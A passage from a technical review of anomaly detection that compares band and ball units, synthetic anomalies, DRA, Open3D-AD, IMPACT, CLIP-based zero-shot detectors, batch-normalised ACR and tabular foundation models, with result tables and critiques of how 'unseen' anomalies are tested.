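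### Thyroid disease and factory defects

The thyroid test comes closer to the conditions the theory requires. Each patient had 21 measurements, and the networks had 200 hidden units, more than enough for bands to close the region. Lau and colleagues trained the networks on healthy patients and patients with an overactive thyroid, then added patients with a "subnormal" thyroid to the test.

| Detector | Overactive (known) | Subnormal (unseen) |
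|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.889 | 0.340 |
| Network with half-space units | 0.907 | 0.459 |
| Network with band units | 0.934 | 0.596 |
| Network with ball units | 0.030 | 0.082 |

Bands improved detection of the unseen condition by 0.137, several times the variation between runs, and detection of the known condition by 0.027. The ball units failed even with 21 measurements. The thyroid comparison did not include a detector trained only on healthy patients, so it cannot show whether using bands and labelled patients together works better than that.

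For factory defects, Lau and colleagues used MVTec, a collection of photographs of intact and damaged products. A pretrained image model converted each photograph into 1,024 numbers. With only about 300 training images per product, they used a single output unit and no hidden layer. One type of defect supplied the known anomalies, often around ten images, and the defects in the test were all of other types.

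The band unit did better than the half-space unit on four of the six products, tied on hazelnuts and did slightly worse on leather. Its largest gain was on capsules, from 0.918 to 0.947. On pills, the band unit scored higher for every type of defect, with 0.573 against 0.470 for faulty imprints, but for several types the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The ball unit was the worst of the three on every product, scoring between 0.783 and 0.908.

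One band in 1,024 dimensions leaves 1,023 directions open, so this was not a test of closed regions either. The small gains are evidence that checking for departures on both sides of a plane can work better than checking on one side.

### Closed regions in a network's features

Many detectors draw the boundary around features computed by a network rather than around the original measurements. Bendale (2016) introduced an early example, OpenMax, a network layer that estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class, and proved that it bounds open space risk. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a system that identifies drones by their radio signals and surrounds each known type with an ellipsoid. The system measures a signal's distance from each type's average features, adjusted for how much those features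 normally vary. It rejects the signal as unknown if the distance to the closest type is more than three standard deviations above the training mean for that type.

A closed boundary around the features may still accept an unbounded set of inputs. If a network's only feature were the sum of two measurements, a detector that accepted sums between −1 and 1 would accept an infinitely long band of inputs, including (1000, −1000). The ellipsoid therefore rejects an unfamiliar drone only if the network maps the drone's signal to features outside the ellipsoid.

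Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, consider it nearly impossible to bound an infinite open space directly. They train a network to separate the features of known classes from those of sample anomalies. Their detector rejects inputs whose features lie close to the average for those anomalies and accepts all others, so it bounds the anomalies rather than the normal data. The detector had an AUROC of 0.975 when animals from CIFAR-10 were the known classes and vehicles the unknown ones. But half of the unknown classes had supplied training examples, so the score does not measure performance on unseen anomalies alone.

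*Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses an idea closer to equality separation, but without band units or labelled anomalies. Its detector, DEAN, combines many networks that learn patterns in normal data, and looks for inputs that deviate from those patterns. DEAN was competitive with 19 existing methods on 121 datasets. The idea that normal data obey learnable relations therefore has support beyond the experiments on bands.

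Anomalies that resemble normal data remain a problem for all these designs, because they can fall inside even a tight boundary. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tries to catch such inputs by adding conditions. An input must lie close enough to examples of a class, fit that class clearly better than any other, and have neighbours that mostly belong to it. The class must also be geometrically separable from its competitors. A serious failure on any one condition raises the risk score, even if the input passes the distance check.

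Extra conditions help only if the anomaly differs from normal data in something the detector measures. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) studied experiments that hold out one class of a dataset as the anomaly and treat a mixture of the others as normal. When the held-out class overlapped the normal mixture in the features, anomaly scores could separate the two no better than chance, or could reverse, so that anomalies looked more normal than the normal data. Whether high or low scores indicated an anomaly could depend on which class was held out, so an operator facing unseen anomalies would not know which way to read the scores.

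## Training with synthetic anomalies

Band and ball units change the shape of the region a network can accept. An engineer can instead keep an ordinary network and add artificial points, labelled as anomalies, to its training data. In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Lau and colleagues use the simplest kind of synthetic anomaly, a point drawn at random with every possible input equally likely. They rescale each measurement to between 0 and 1 and usually generate as many random points as real training examples. They then train an ordinary classifier to separate the normal data from the known and synthetic anomalies together.

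### Filling the empty regions

A plain classifier treats h₋, the density of known anomalies, as the density of all anomalies. With synthetic anomalies added, the density of the anomaly class becomes:

h₂(x) = s̃ × h₋(x) + (1 − s̃)

The share of the anomaly class's weight that goes to known anomalies is s̃. The remaining 1 − s̃ goes to the uniform distribution, which has density 1 when every measurement lies between 0 and 1. h₂ is therefore at least 1 − s̃, so the ratio h₁/h₂ is small wherever normal data are rare enough, which removes the false negative modeling problem.

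Setting s̃ to 1 gives the plain classifier, and setting it to 0 gives the normal-only rule that rejects the rarest inputs. Values in between combine the two.

To train the network, Lau and colleagues use the hinge loss, ℓ(u) = max(0, 1 − u). If f(x) is the network's output, positive for normal and negative for anomalous, training minimises:

s × average of ℓ(f(x)) over normal examples
+ (1 − s) × s̃ × average of ℓ(−f(x)) over known anomalies
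+ (1 − s) × (1 − s̃) × average of ℓ(−f(x)) over synthetic anomalies

The share s is the weight given to normal data, and it sets the threshold on the ratio at (1 − s)/s. Each group's weight is separate from its size, so extra synthetic points make the third average more precise without increasing its weight. If training instead counts every point equally, extra synthetic points also reduce the influence of the known anomalies.

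### The one-dimensional example again

As before, normal data follow N(0,1) and known anomalies follow N(4,1). The engineer now adds synthetic anomalies spread evenly between −10 and 10 and gives them half the weight of the anomaly class. Their density is 1/20, so they contribute 0.025 to h₂ throughout that range.

At x = −4, the density of normal data is 0.00013 and that of known anomalies is practically zero. Without synthetic anomalies, the ratio of normal to anomaly density was about 26 billion. Adding them raises the anomaly density to about 0.025, so the ratio falls to about 0.00013/0.025 = 0.005 and the classifier flags the input. The table shows the effect with a threshold of 1.

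| Training anomalies | Accepted as normal | False positive rate | Recall at 4 (known) | Recall at −4 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | Below 2 | 2.3% | 98% | 0.0000001% |
| Known, plus a spread from −10 to 10 | −2.35 to 2.01 | 3.1% | 98% | 95% |
| Known, plus a spread from −100 to 100 | −3.19 to 2.16 | 1.6% | 97% | 79% |

With the narrower spread, the classifier now flags normal data below −2.35, which is about 0.9% of normal data. These false alarms are the main drawback of catching the unseen anomalies. About a fifth of the synthetic points fall inside the accepted region, where their labels are misleading, but they do little harm because normal data are much denser there. At x = 0, normal data are still about 16 times as dense as the synthetic points.

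The last row shows that the range matters too. A wider range spreads the same weight more thinly, so the classifier accepts inputs further from the normal data. If the engineer sets the range from the smallest and largest training values, a single extreme value can widen it.

### A smoother function to learn

Lau and colleagues also argue that synthetic anomalies make the classifier easier to learn. In their analysis, the ideal output at x is:

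[s × h₁(x) − (1 − s) × h₂(x)] / [s × h₁(x) + (1 − s) × h₂(x)]

The ideal output is 1 where only normal data occur and −1 where only anomalies do. If normal data and known anomalies occupy regions that touch without overlapping, the ideal output jumps from 1 to −1 at the border. An ordinary neural network's output is continuous, so it must differ from the ideal by at least 1 somewhere. Lau and colleagues' bound on the classification error depends on the largest difference between the two outputs, and may guarantee nothing when that difference is 1. Adding evenly spread synthetic anomalies removes the jump, provided the densities of the normal data and known anomalies are continuous.

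The classifier can still work without the guarantee. A network whose output passes smoothly through zero at the border classifies every input correctly, even though its values there are far from ideal.

The smoother function can also flag normal data as anomalous. Suppose normal data have a triangular density between 0.5 and 1, known anomalies have the same shape between 0 and 0.5, and all the weights are one half. The best classifier for the original data makes no errors, but once synthetic anomalies are added, the best classifier flags the low-density edges of the normal region, which hold about 1.6% of normal data.

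### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Lau and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a suitably designed network approaches the best classifier for the mixture. Let N be the size of the smallest of the three training groups: normal data, known anomalies and synthetic anomalies. With high probability, the network's error exceeds the lowest possible error by no more than a constant times:

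((log N)⁴ / N)^r, where r = α(q + 1) / (d + α(q + 2))

Here d is the number of measurements, α describes how smooth the ideal output is, and q is larger when fewer inputs are ambiguous. Apart from the logarithm, this rate is the best that any method can guarantee under the same assumptions.

The theorem applies only to the assumed mixture of known anomalies and evenly spread ones. If future anomalies cluster in one small region, a classifier can be nearly perfect on the mixture and still miss all of them. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that unseen anomalies will probably be more concentrated than the even spread. In their experiments, average precision was usually perfect on validation data containing synthetic anomalies, but it could be low on unseen anomalies, especially in text.

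The bound depends on the smallest group, so a factory with ten labelled defects cannot improve its guarantee by collecting more normal images or generating more random points. The number of measurements affects the bound even more. The next table sets α and q to 1 and ignores the logarithm.

| Measurements | Exponent r | Increase in data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 6 times |
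| 21 (thyroid patients) | 0.08 | 4,096 times |
| 119 (network connections) | 0.016 | 2 × 10¹⁸ times |
| 1,024 (factory images) | 0.002 | More than 10¹⁵⁴ times |

The theorem also describes a network too large to build. For 119 measurements, the network would need at least 18 layers and a width of more than 10⁵¹ units, whereas the experiments used two hidden layers of 678 units. When Lau and colleagues tried 8 or 17 hidden layers, the networks scored exactly at chance because the training signal vanished. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but cannot explain the experimental results.

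### Results on unseen anomalies

Lau and colleagues tested the method on datasets of network connections, thyroid patients, heartbeats, factory photographs and harmful text. They trained five kinds of detector with and without synthetic anomalies and compared average precision over three runs. The detectors were the plain classifier, a network with band units, DROCC (which already generates its own hard-to-classify anomalies), the autoencoding binary classifier and Deep SAD.

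| Detector | Unseen categories improved, of 24 | Known categories improved, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 19 | 5 |
| Network with band units | 16 (3 tied) | 7 |
| DROCC | 19 (3 tied) | 5 |
| Autoencoding binary classifier | 18 | 2 |
| Deep SAD | 9 (1 tied) | 2 |

The factory photographs supply 14 of the 24 unseen categories, one for each product, so they dominate these counts. For example, the autoencoding binary classifier's 18 improvements include all 14 photograph categories but only four of the other ten. Deep SAD was the only detector that got worse more often than it got better. Lau and colleagues suspect that synthetic anomalies dilute the information from known anomalies in these two detectors, which both rely on an autoencoder.

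The plain classifier improved most clearly on the network attacks. This table shows its average precision as the number of synthetic anomalies rises from zero to 20 times the number of real training examples.

| Synthetic anomalies per real example | Denial of service | Probe | Remote access | Privilege escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.598 | 0.513 |
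| 1 | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.801 | 0.649 | 0.633 | 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.763 | 0.503 | 0.553 | 0.298 |
| Chance | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.007 |

The paper gives the known attack as remote access in its description of the experiment but as privilege escalation in its results tables. Lau and colleagues say they chose the attack with the fewest training examples, which fits privilege escalation better, since it is by far the rarest attack in the test. If remote access was the known attack, the plain classifier improved on 18 unseen categories and six known ones. Denial of service and probes were unseen in either case, and the plain classifier went from below chance to well above it on both.

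In Lau and colleagues' earlier experiment on the same collection, an isolation forest trained only on normal data did better still, with an average precision of about 0.96 on both. The two experiments may have prepared the data differently, but the gaps are large. Synthetic anomalies undid much of the harm from training a classifier on one kind of attack, while the isolation forest avoided that harm altogether. The classifier did better on privilege escalation, where the forest had done poorly.

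For thyroid patients, synthetic anomalies raised average precision on the unseen condition, an overactive thyroid, from 0.565 to 0.817. They also made training more reliable, with the standard deviation between runs falling from 0.465 to 0.039. At least one of the three runs without synthetic anomalies must have scored poorly. On heartbeats, the plain classifier's score fell slightly with synthetic anomalies, from 0.854 to 0.846.

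### A space too large to fill

Lau and colleagues hope that random points will mark the empty regions around the data as anomalous. They acknowledge that this takes many points when there are many measurements, because nobody knows which regions future anomalies will occupy.

Covering the space of possible anomalies with synthetic ones quickly becomes impossible as the number of measurements grows. The thyroid data have 21 measurements. If each is classed only as high or low, there are 2²¹ combinations, or about two million, and the roughly 4,000 synthetic patients can cover at most 0.2% of them. The factory images have 1,024 measurements. In a space with that many dimensions and sides of length 1, almost any two random points are between 12 and 14 units apart, so no synthetic point is likely to be close to a particular future defect.

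The gains on network attacks must therefore have another explanation. A ratio of 0.001 means only about 70 synthetic connections, too few to fill a space with 119 dimensions, yet these produced most of the improvement on denial of service and all of it on probes. More likely, a few scattered counter-examples stop the network from relying solely on what distinguishes normal connections from the known attack, so it also learns what normal connections have in common.

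Random points are less useful as examples of subtle anomalies. A randomly generated patient record has implausible values on many measurements at once, whereas a real anomalous record may have only one or two slightly unusual values. A classifier can learn to reject the random records without learning to recognise the real anomalies. This is the main reason to generate more realistic synthetic anomalies.

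### Borrowed images and pasted patches

Outlier exposure takes its training anomalies from an unrelated collection of real data. It assumes that whatever separates normal data from these examples will also separate normal data from future anomalies. The method worked well for the classifiers that Ruff and colleagues trained with random photographs as the anomalies. A cracked machine part is harder to detect this way, because it looks far more like an intact part than a random photograph does.

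Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, make anomalies from normal images. Their detector, DRA, uses CutMix, which copies a random rectangle from a normal image, changes its colours and pastes it back in a different place. For three medical collections, they instead use outlier exposure with images from a separate medical collection.

DRA trains one part of its network on the known anomalies and another on the synthetic ones. A third part subtracts each input's features from the average features of five normal reference images and learns from the difference. All three score an image by its most suspicious patches, because most real defects affect only a small area. DRA adds the three scores and subtracts a fourth, which measures how normal the whole image looks.

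Ding and colleagues designed DRA on the assumption that a future anomaly will resemble a known one, resemble a synthetic one, or differ recognisably from the reference images. They report that it outperformed five rival methods on nine image collections.

DRA's results were much weaker when other researchers adapted it to different data. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions on 3D scans of industrial parts. With five labelled examples per class, the versions had AUROCs of 0.642 and 0.671 on unseen defects, and on another collection of scans both were close to chance. *IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DRA on time series, with known and unseen anomalies mixed together. Its mean AUROC ranged from 0.459 on spoken digits to 0.727 on handwriting. Both groups replaced DRA's image network with one suited to their data, so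 these results are weak evidence of how well DRA works on photographs, but they show that a way of making anomalies may not transfer to a new kind of data.

### Deformed scans

Open3D-AD, Liang and colleagues' detector, makes anomalies by deforming small areas of normal scans. This assumes that future defects will also be local changes in shape. A scratch or dent fits that description, but a missing component might not.

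Open3D-AD stores 1,000 representative features from normal scans and 1,000 from known and synthetic anomalies. Before settling on the second group, it discards the anomalous features closest to the normal ones, because a deformed scan is still normal over most of its surface. Each point on a new scan then gets the score:

(1 − 0.3 × distance to stored anomalies) × distance to stored normal features

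The part's score is the highest score of any of its points. Under the formula, an unfamiliar defect must be farther from normal than a familiar one to get the same score.

On unseen defects in washers, screws and similar parts, Open3D-AD had an AUROC of 0.844 with five labelled examples per class, far ahead of both versions of DRA. But the synthetic anomalies had almost nothing to do with it. Liang and colleagues built the detector up one step at a time:

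| Version | AUROC on unseen defects |
|---|---|
| Normal features only | 0.831 |
| Known anomalies added | 0.832 |
| Synthetic anomalies added | 0.832 |
| Anomalous features close to normal removed | 0.844 |

The synthetic anomalies added 0.0005 before rounding, about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. The normal-only version already had most of the lead over DRA. Doubling the number of labelled examples lowered AUROC to 0.827, although the detector became better at locating the defective points.

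### Shifted features in recordings

Zhou and colleagues argue that cutting and flipping, which work on images, produce unrealistic recordings. Flipping part of a heart recording, for example, gives a pattern that no heart could produce. Their method, IMPACT, therefore alters the features that a network computes from a recording rather than the recording itself.

The method first trains a network, then estimates how each training example affects the loss on a validation set. For a training example z and a validation example v, the estimate is:

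Influence = −∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If the total over the validation set is positive, giving z more weight would increase the validation loss. If such a z is labelled normal, IMPACT treats it as a hidden anomaly and changes its label.

The method selects the least helpful of the remaining normal examples, on the theory that they lie near the edge of the normal region. It shifts their features slightly in the direction that would raise the validation loss most, and labels the results as anomalies. This assumes that future anomalies lie just beyond the edge of normal data, in the directions where the network is most vulnerable.

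Zhou and colleagues prove that the shifted features follow a different distribution from the originals and that, to a first approximation, training on them reduces the validation loss. Neither result guarantees that the shifted features resemble future anomalies. The validation set is a random fifth of the training data, so it contains no labelled examples of the unseen kinds.

For the main test, the researchers labelled ten anomalies of one kind. The table shows the mean AUROC separately for known and unseen kinds, alongside the best of three rival methods.

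| Recordings | IMPACT, known kind | IMPACT, unseen kinds | Best rival, unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 0.990 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Spoken digits | 0.795 | 0.618 | 0.594 |
| Heart recordings | 0.654 | 0.628 | 0.612 |
| Brain recordings (seizures) | 0.850 | 0.720 | 0.679 |

IMPACT did best on all four collections, but its lead on unseen kinds was only 0.016 to 0.041, small enough that the choice of settings could affect it. In three of the four, it did far better on the known kind than on unseen kinds. On handwriting and spoken digits, labelling more anomalies of the same kind made generalisation worse.

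How IMPACT generates anomalies seems to matter. On tests that mixed known and unseen kinds of anomaly, shifting features in random directions raised AUROC by 0.008 to 0.034 over training without this step. Using the estimated directions added another 0.027 to 0.128. The generated features were also statistically closer to those of real unseen anomalies than the output of four other methods was.

These gains contrast with the negligible effect in Open3D-AD, perhaps because the detectors compute their scores differently. Open3D-AD mainly measures distance from normal data, so it already gives unfamiliar regions high anomaly scores. IMPACT relies more on a network trained to recognise anomalies, which needs examples beyond the known kind. Lau and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since synthetic anomalies helped their plain classifier far more often than they helped Deep SAD, which measures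 distance from a centre.

However, IMPACT's test does not strictly measure zero-shot generalisation. Zhou and colleagues mixed unlabelled anomalies into the normal training data at a rate of 2%, and these could include the supposedly unseen kinds. When IMPACT finds and relabels one of these, it gains a training example of a kind that was meant to be absent from training. Without the relabelled examples, its mean AUROC on the mixed tests fell by 0.005 to 0.031. The rival methods had the same unlabelled anomalies in their training data, but most treated them as normal, which could have taught them to miss anomalies of those kinds.

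## Detectors built on pretrained models

An engineer can start from a model already trained on broad data instead of inventing anomalies. A model trained on captioned pictures has learned which images people describe as cracked or stained, so it can flag a cracked part without training examples from that factory. The engineer still has to define what is normal, using a written description, a batch of mostly normal inputs or some labelled rows in a table.

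### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

When the drone detector flags a jeep, the kind of anomaly is new but the normal class is familiar. Researchers who build on pretrained models usually call a detector "zero-shot" when its normal class is also new. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines the term as using no images from the target domain in training or in use. A hazelnut detector counts as zero-shot if its makers never trained it on hazelnuts, even if they trained it on labelled cracks in other products.

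Many "zero-shot" detectors learn from labelled defects on some products and are tested on different products. In the tests in *MoECLIP* (2026), detectors that need training learn from VisA, a collection of product photographs with labelled defects, before being tested on other collections such as MVTec. For the test on VisA, they learn from MVTec instead. If the training photographs show cracks in other objects, a crack in a hazelnut is a known kind of anomaly on a new object. A high score therefore shows that the detector can handle new products, but not necessarily new kinds of defect.

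### Comparing an image with descriptions of damage

CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, converts both images and phrases into lists of numbers, so that an image and a matching phrase end up close together. An engineer can therefore describe an anomaly in words instead of collecting examples. WinCLIP, an influential detector from 2023, does this with handwritten phrases. Figueira, D'Amicantonio and Bondarau (2026), in *RADIOlogy*, reuse its phrases in a detector that needs no further training:

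1. Combine 22 templates, such as "a photo of a {}", with phrases for intact and damaged objects, such as "flawless hazelnut" and "hazelnut with defect".
2. Encode all the phrases, then average the intact ones into a vector tₙ and the damaged ones into a vector tₐ.
3. Encode the image as a vector v and compute its anomaly score:

μ(v) = ⟨v, tₐ⟩ − ⟨v, tₙ⟩

The brackets denote similarity. The subtraction matters because both descriptions mention a hazelnut, so any clear picture of a hazelnut resembles both. Suppose an intact nut has a similarity of 0.30 to "damaged" and 0.33 to "intact", while a cracked nut in a darker picture has 0.27 and 0.24. Similarity to "damaged" alone would rank the intact nut as more anomalous. Subtracting gives −0.03 for the intact nut and 0.03 for the cracked one, which ranks them correctly.

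A small scratch may hardly change the encoding of a whole image, so WinCLIP also encodes many overlapping crops. RADIOlogy avoids the need for crops by using a newer image encoder whose features for each small patch match text better. On MVTec, patch features from a standard CLIP model ranked damaged pixels worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.347, while encoders of the newer type scored between 0.75 and 0.87.

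Other detectors train on anomalies from another dataset. AnomalyCLIP replaces most of the handwritten phrase with vectors it learns from labelled defects, and it drops the product's name so that the same description of damage can serve any product. *Cross-Encoder Anchor Refinement for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents CEAR, which also learns from labelled defects but uses no text.

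*AnomalyVFM* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2026) uses artificial defects instead. A language model lists plausible defects for each of 100 objects, and an image generator adds them to pictures of those objects. A filter discards pictures in which no defect appeared. Training on 10,000 such images gives a detector that needs no text input when used. Without the filter, its mean AUROC was 3.8 points lower.

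The table gives AUROC for whole images. Ranges show where papers report different results for the same detector.

| Detector | Anomalies used to adapt the model | MVTec | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | None | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.78 |
| AnomalyCLIP | Labelled defects in other products | 0.92 | 0.81–0.82 |
| CEAR | Labelled defects in other products | 0.924 | 0.848 |
| AnomalyVFM | Generated defects | 0.949 | 0.936 |
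| RADIOlogy | None | 0.960 | 0.854 |

RADIOlogy leads on MVTec and AnomalyVFM leads on VisA. Across the seven industrial datasets that both papers use, AnomalyVFM averages 0.945 and RADIOlogy 0.926. Small gaps between papers mean little, because test conditions differ. For WinCLIP on KolektorSDD, another defect dataset, Figueira and colleagues report 0.770 and Fučka and colleagues report 0.933. The gap is even larger for the detector VisualAD on VisA. *LUMIN* (2026) reran it and obtained 0.477, while Ji and colleagues list it at 0.847.

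A detector that ranks images well still needs a threshold for deciding which ones to flag. Lee (2026), in *Deciding Without Pointing*, tested Clef-flash, a model that answers a question about an image with a probability for each possible answer. Its AUROC on MVTec was 0.924, but at the default threshold it caught only 43.6% of defects. Setting the threshold with thirty normal images, which a strictly zero-shot detector would not use, raised recall to 71.2%, with a false positive rate of 3.6%.

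### Anomalies that the descriptions do not cover

These detectors assume that a future anomaly will look like something people call damage, or like the defects used in training. Lu, Zhou and Jin (2026) tested the second assumption in *Robust Zero-shot Anomaly Detection under Limited Auxiliary Anomaly Priors*. They trained five detectors on MVTec, which has varied defects, and again on a collection of only texture flaws. With the narrower training set, mean average precision on other datasets was 9.9 to 23.3 points lower.

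AnomalyCLIP's AUROC on VisA fell from 0.817 to 0.668, well below the 0.76 to 0.78 that other papers report for WinCLIP, which uses no labelled anomalies. As with the detectors that Ye and colleagues studied, training on a narrow set of labelled anomalies can be worse than training on none. Lu and colleagues reduced the drop to 5.3 points with a detector that also uses a language model's descriptions of many kinds of defect.

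Vocabulary matters for detectors that rely on handwritten phrases. For medical scans, Figueira and colleagues swapped "with defect" and similar phrases for clinical ones such as "with a lesion", and reached a mean AUROC of 0.973 on three collections of head and brain scans. Choosing these phrases required knowing that lesions were the relevant anomaly.

Words have less influence on some other detectors. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) points out that training the image side against fixed phrases can compensate for changes in those phrases. In *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions to three detectors, one of each main type. Changing the wording had little effect unless they removed the object's name. They also asked the detectors to inspect one part of an object and ignore defects elsewhere. AUROC fell from 0.903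 to 0.663 when the test included images with defects elsewhere, labelled as normal.

### Logical anomalies

Some anomalies involve no damage. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes logical anomalies as breaking rules about which parts are present, how many there are, where they go or how they combine. For example, a box might contain two intact screws when it should contain three. Most visual detectors look for a small, unusual-looking region, but *EviRef* (2026) notes that a logical anomaly may not have one.

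Lee tested Clef-flash on MVTec LOCO, a dataset with both structural anomalies, such as scratches, and logical ones. The model had an AUROC of 0.710 on structural anomalies but 0.466 on logical ones, no better than guessing. Adding one sentence that described the correct contents of each product raised the AUROC on logical anomalies to 0.705. This is strong evidence that the model lacked the rule for what each product should contain, rather than the ability to apply it. However, only the ranking improved. With the added sentence, the model flagged good products almost as often as anomalous ones at the default threshold.

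Normal reference images can supply the rule instead. *CASCADE* (2026) gives a vision-language model three normal images and has it check separate constraints, such as counts, pairings and fill levels. On MVTec LOCO, its strongest version beat the best detector trained on the full set of normal images by 3.9 AUROC points. On *VID-AD* (2026), which adds visual distractions that can trigger false alarms, it led by 11.4 points.

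Assembled equipment remains difficult for these detectors. Samele and colleagues photographed 99 correct electrical panels and 53 faulty ones, with faults such as swapped cable colours and missing screws. Their three detectors had AUROCs of 0.712, 0.505 and 0.315. Pretraining on web images can teach a model what a crack looks like, but not how a particular manufacturer arranges its cable colours.

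### Recentring each batch

A detector can also infer what is normal from the inputs it receives together. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduced Adaptive Centered Representations, or ACR, in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*. Batch normalisation subtracts the batch's mean from each measurement and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The simplest version of the method uses the result directly as a score:

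score(x) = ‖(x − batch mean) / batch standard deviation‖²

Suppose nine machines in a batch of ten run at 20°C and one runs at 30°C. The mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 3, so the nine score 0.11 each and the tenth scores 9. If a hot day raises every temperature by 15 degrees, the scores stay the same. The method can therefore handle a shift in what is normal when it affects the whole batch.

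Raw measurements are rarely this tidy, so ACR puts batch normalisation inside a neural network and trains it on many related datasets. In each training batch, about 80% of the examples come from one dataset and count as normal, while the rest come from other datasets and count as anomalies. One version pulls the normal examples towards a fixed centre and pushes the anomalies away, as Deep SAD does. The network learns to map the majority of any batch to the centre, even if the batch comes from a dataset that was absent from training.

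Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the average loss can be on a new dataset than on the training data. The limit is proportional to the statistical distance between the two datasets after normalisation. They do not bound that distance. Normalisation gives the datasets the same mean and variance, but they can still differ in other ways.

ACR did best where pretrained image models had little relevant training data. On medical images of organs, with both the normal and the anomalous organ absent from training, its AUROC was 0.811 when 1% of inputs were anomalies, compared with 0.526 for a detector based on CLIP. On MVTec, ACR was trained on 14 products and tested on the fifteenth. It located damaged pixels better than WinCLIP, with an AUROC of 0.925 against 0.851, but was worse at classifying whole images, scoring 0.858 against 0.918. RADIOlogy has since nearly matched ACR's pixel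 score, reaching 0.922, and does not need a batch.

ACR also works on tabular data. Li and colleagues trained it on network traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested it on traffic from 2014 and 2015. With 1% anomalies, its AUROC was 0.625, while none of ten other detectors exceeded 0.496. ACR clearly outperformed the others, but its performance was still weak. The comparison also favours ACR, because it adjusts to each test batch, while most of the other detectors relied on what they had learned from the old traffic.

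ACR takes for granted that anomalies are a minority of every batch. If a share p of the batch consists of identical anomalies and the rest of identical normal inputs, the simple score gives:

Anomaly: (1 − p) / p  Normal input: p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.1 these are 9 and 0.11. At p = 0.5 both are 1, and when p is higher, the normal inputs get the higher scores. In the experiments, raising the share of anomalies from 1% to 20% lowered AUROC by at most about three points. But a flood of attack traffic, or a fault that damages every part on a production line, could make anomalies the majority and reverse the ranking.

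### Reading a table as context

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and LimiX take their definition of normal from rows that the user supplies. Their makers pretrain them on a vast number of synthetic tables, each generated by a different rule. *Tabular Foundation Models are Strong Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) writes the prediction for a new row x as:

p(y | x, X_train, y_train) ≈ F_θ(x, X_train, y_train)

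X_train holds the user's rows, y_train holds their labels, and y is the unknown label of a new row. The model takes the labelled rows and the new row together and outputs a probability for y in a single pass, without changing its parameters θ. In effect, it averages the predictions of many possible rules, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows.

When the labels distinguish normal rows from known anomalies, this approach assumes that some rule for telling the two apart also covers unseen kinds of anomaly. This assumption held fairly well in tests by Yao and colleagues, where foundation models handled unseen anomalies better than specialised methods.

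*MacrOData* (2026) describes a way to use TabPFN with normal rows only. The model predicts each chosen measurement j from all the others, and the anomaly score is the average error:

score(x) = average over j of |xⱼ − predicted xⱼ|

This method can catch contextual anomalies, which are unusual combinations of ordinary values. If a machine normally heats up as it speeds up, a cool machine at full speed gets a high score, even though both readings are common. The method assumes that anomalies break relationships between measurements, so it misses a thief who uses a stolen card for purchases typical of its owner.

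Other models, such as OutFormer, learn to detect outliers during pretraining. As *FoMo X* (2026) explains, their simulated data need one mechanism to generate normal rows and another to generate outliers. The outlier mechanism is an explicit guess about future anomalies. Models without this specialised pretraining can also do well. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) uses a general model's internal features, then fine-tunes the model to pull normal rows together. This gave the highest mean AUROC among the methods compared, whether or not the supposedly normal rows contained anomalies.

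### Were the "unseen" anomalies in the pretraining data?

A kind of anomaly that is absent from a detector's training set can still appear in the data used to pretrain its underlying model. The pretraining data may contain other examples of that kind, such as other cracked hazelnuts, or the test images themselves. Vision-language detectors are meant to draw on such examples, but this makes their results weak evidence of how well they would detect kinds that were also absent from pretraining. Pretraining on the test images would inflate the scores even for familiar kinds. The same doubt applies to the pretrained image encoders in Lau and colleagues' drone study, which may have learned from pictures of jeeps and cranes.

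*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) raises this objection to its own use of CLIP. It cites a check by CLIP's developers, who found that removing overlapping data lowered performance only insignificantly on average. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) disputes that check because the check assumes that the overlapping images follow the same distribution as the rest of the test. Its analysis of a public subset of CLIP's training data suggests that overlap helped on some tests of natural changes in images. Neither analysis covered industrial defects.

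Lee ran a preregistered test of whether Clef-flash had learned from MVTec's test images. If it had, its lead over WinCLIP should shrink on MVTec AD 2, a newer collection from 2025. Clef-flash's AUROC dropped from 0.924 to 0.668, but WinCLIP's dropped further, to 0.548. The lead grew by 0.099 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.169), which was no evidence of exposure under the preregistered rule.

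Lee rightly calls the test weak. WinCLIP was so close to chance on MVTec AD 2 that its score could hardly fall further, and Clef-flash used higher-resolution images. The model's developers have not published its training data, which could also include MVTec AD 2. The large drop does not prove exposure, since MVTec AD 2's images are harder.

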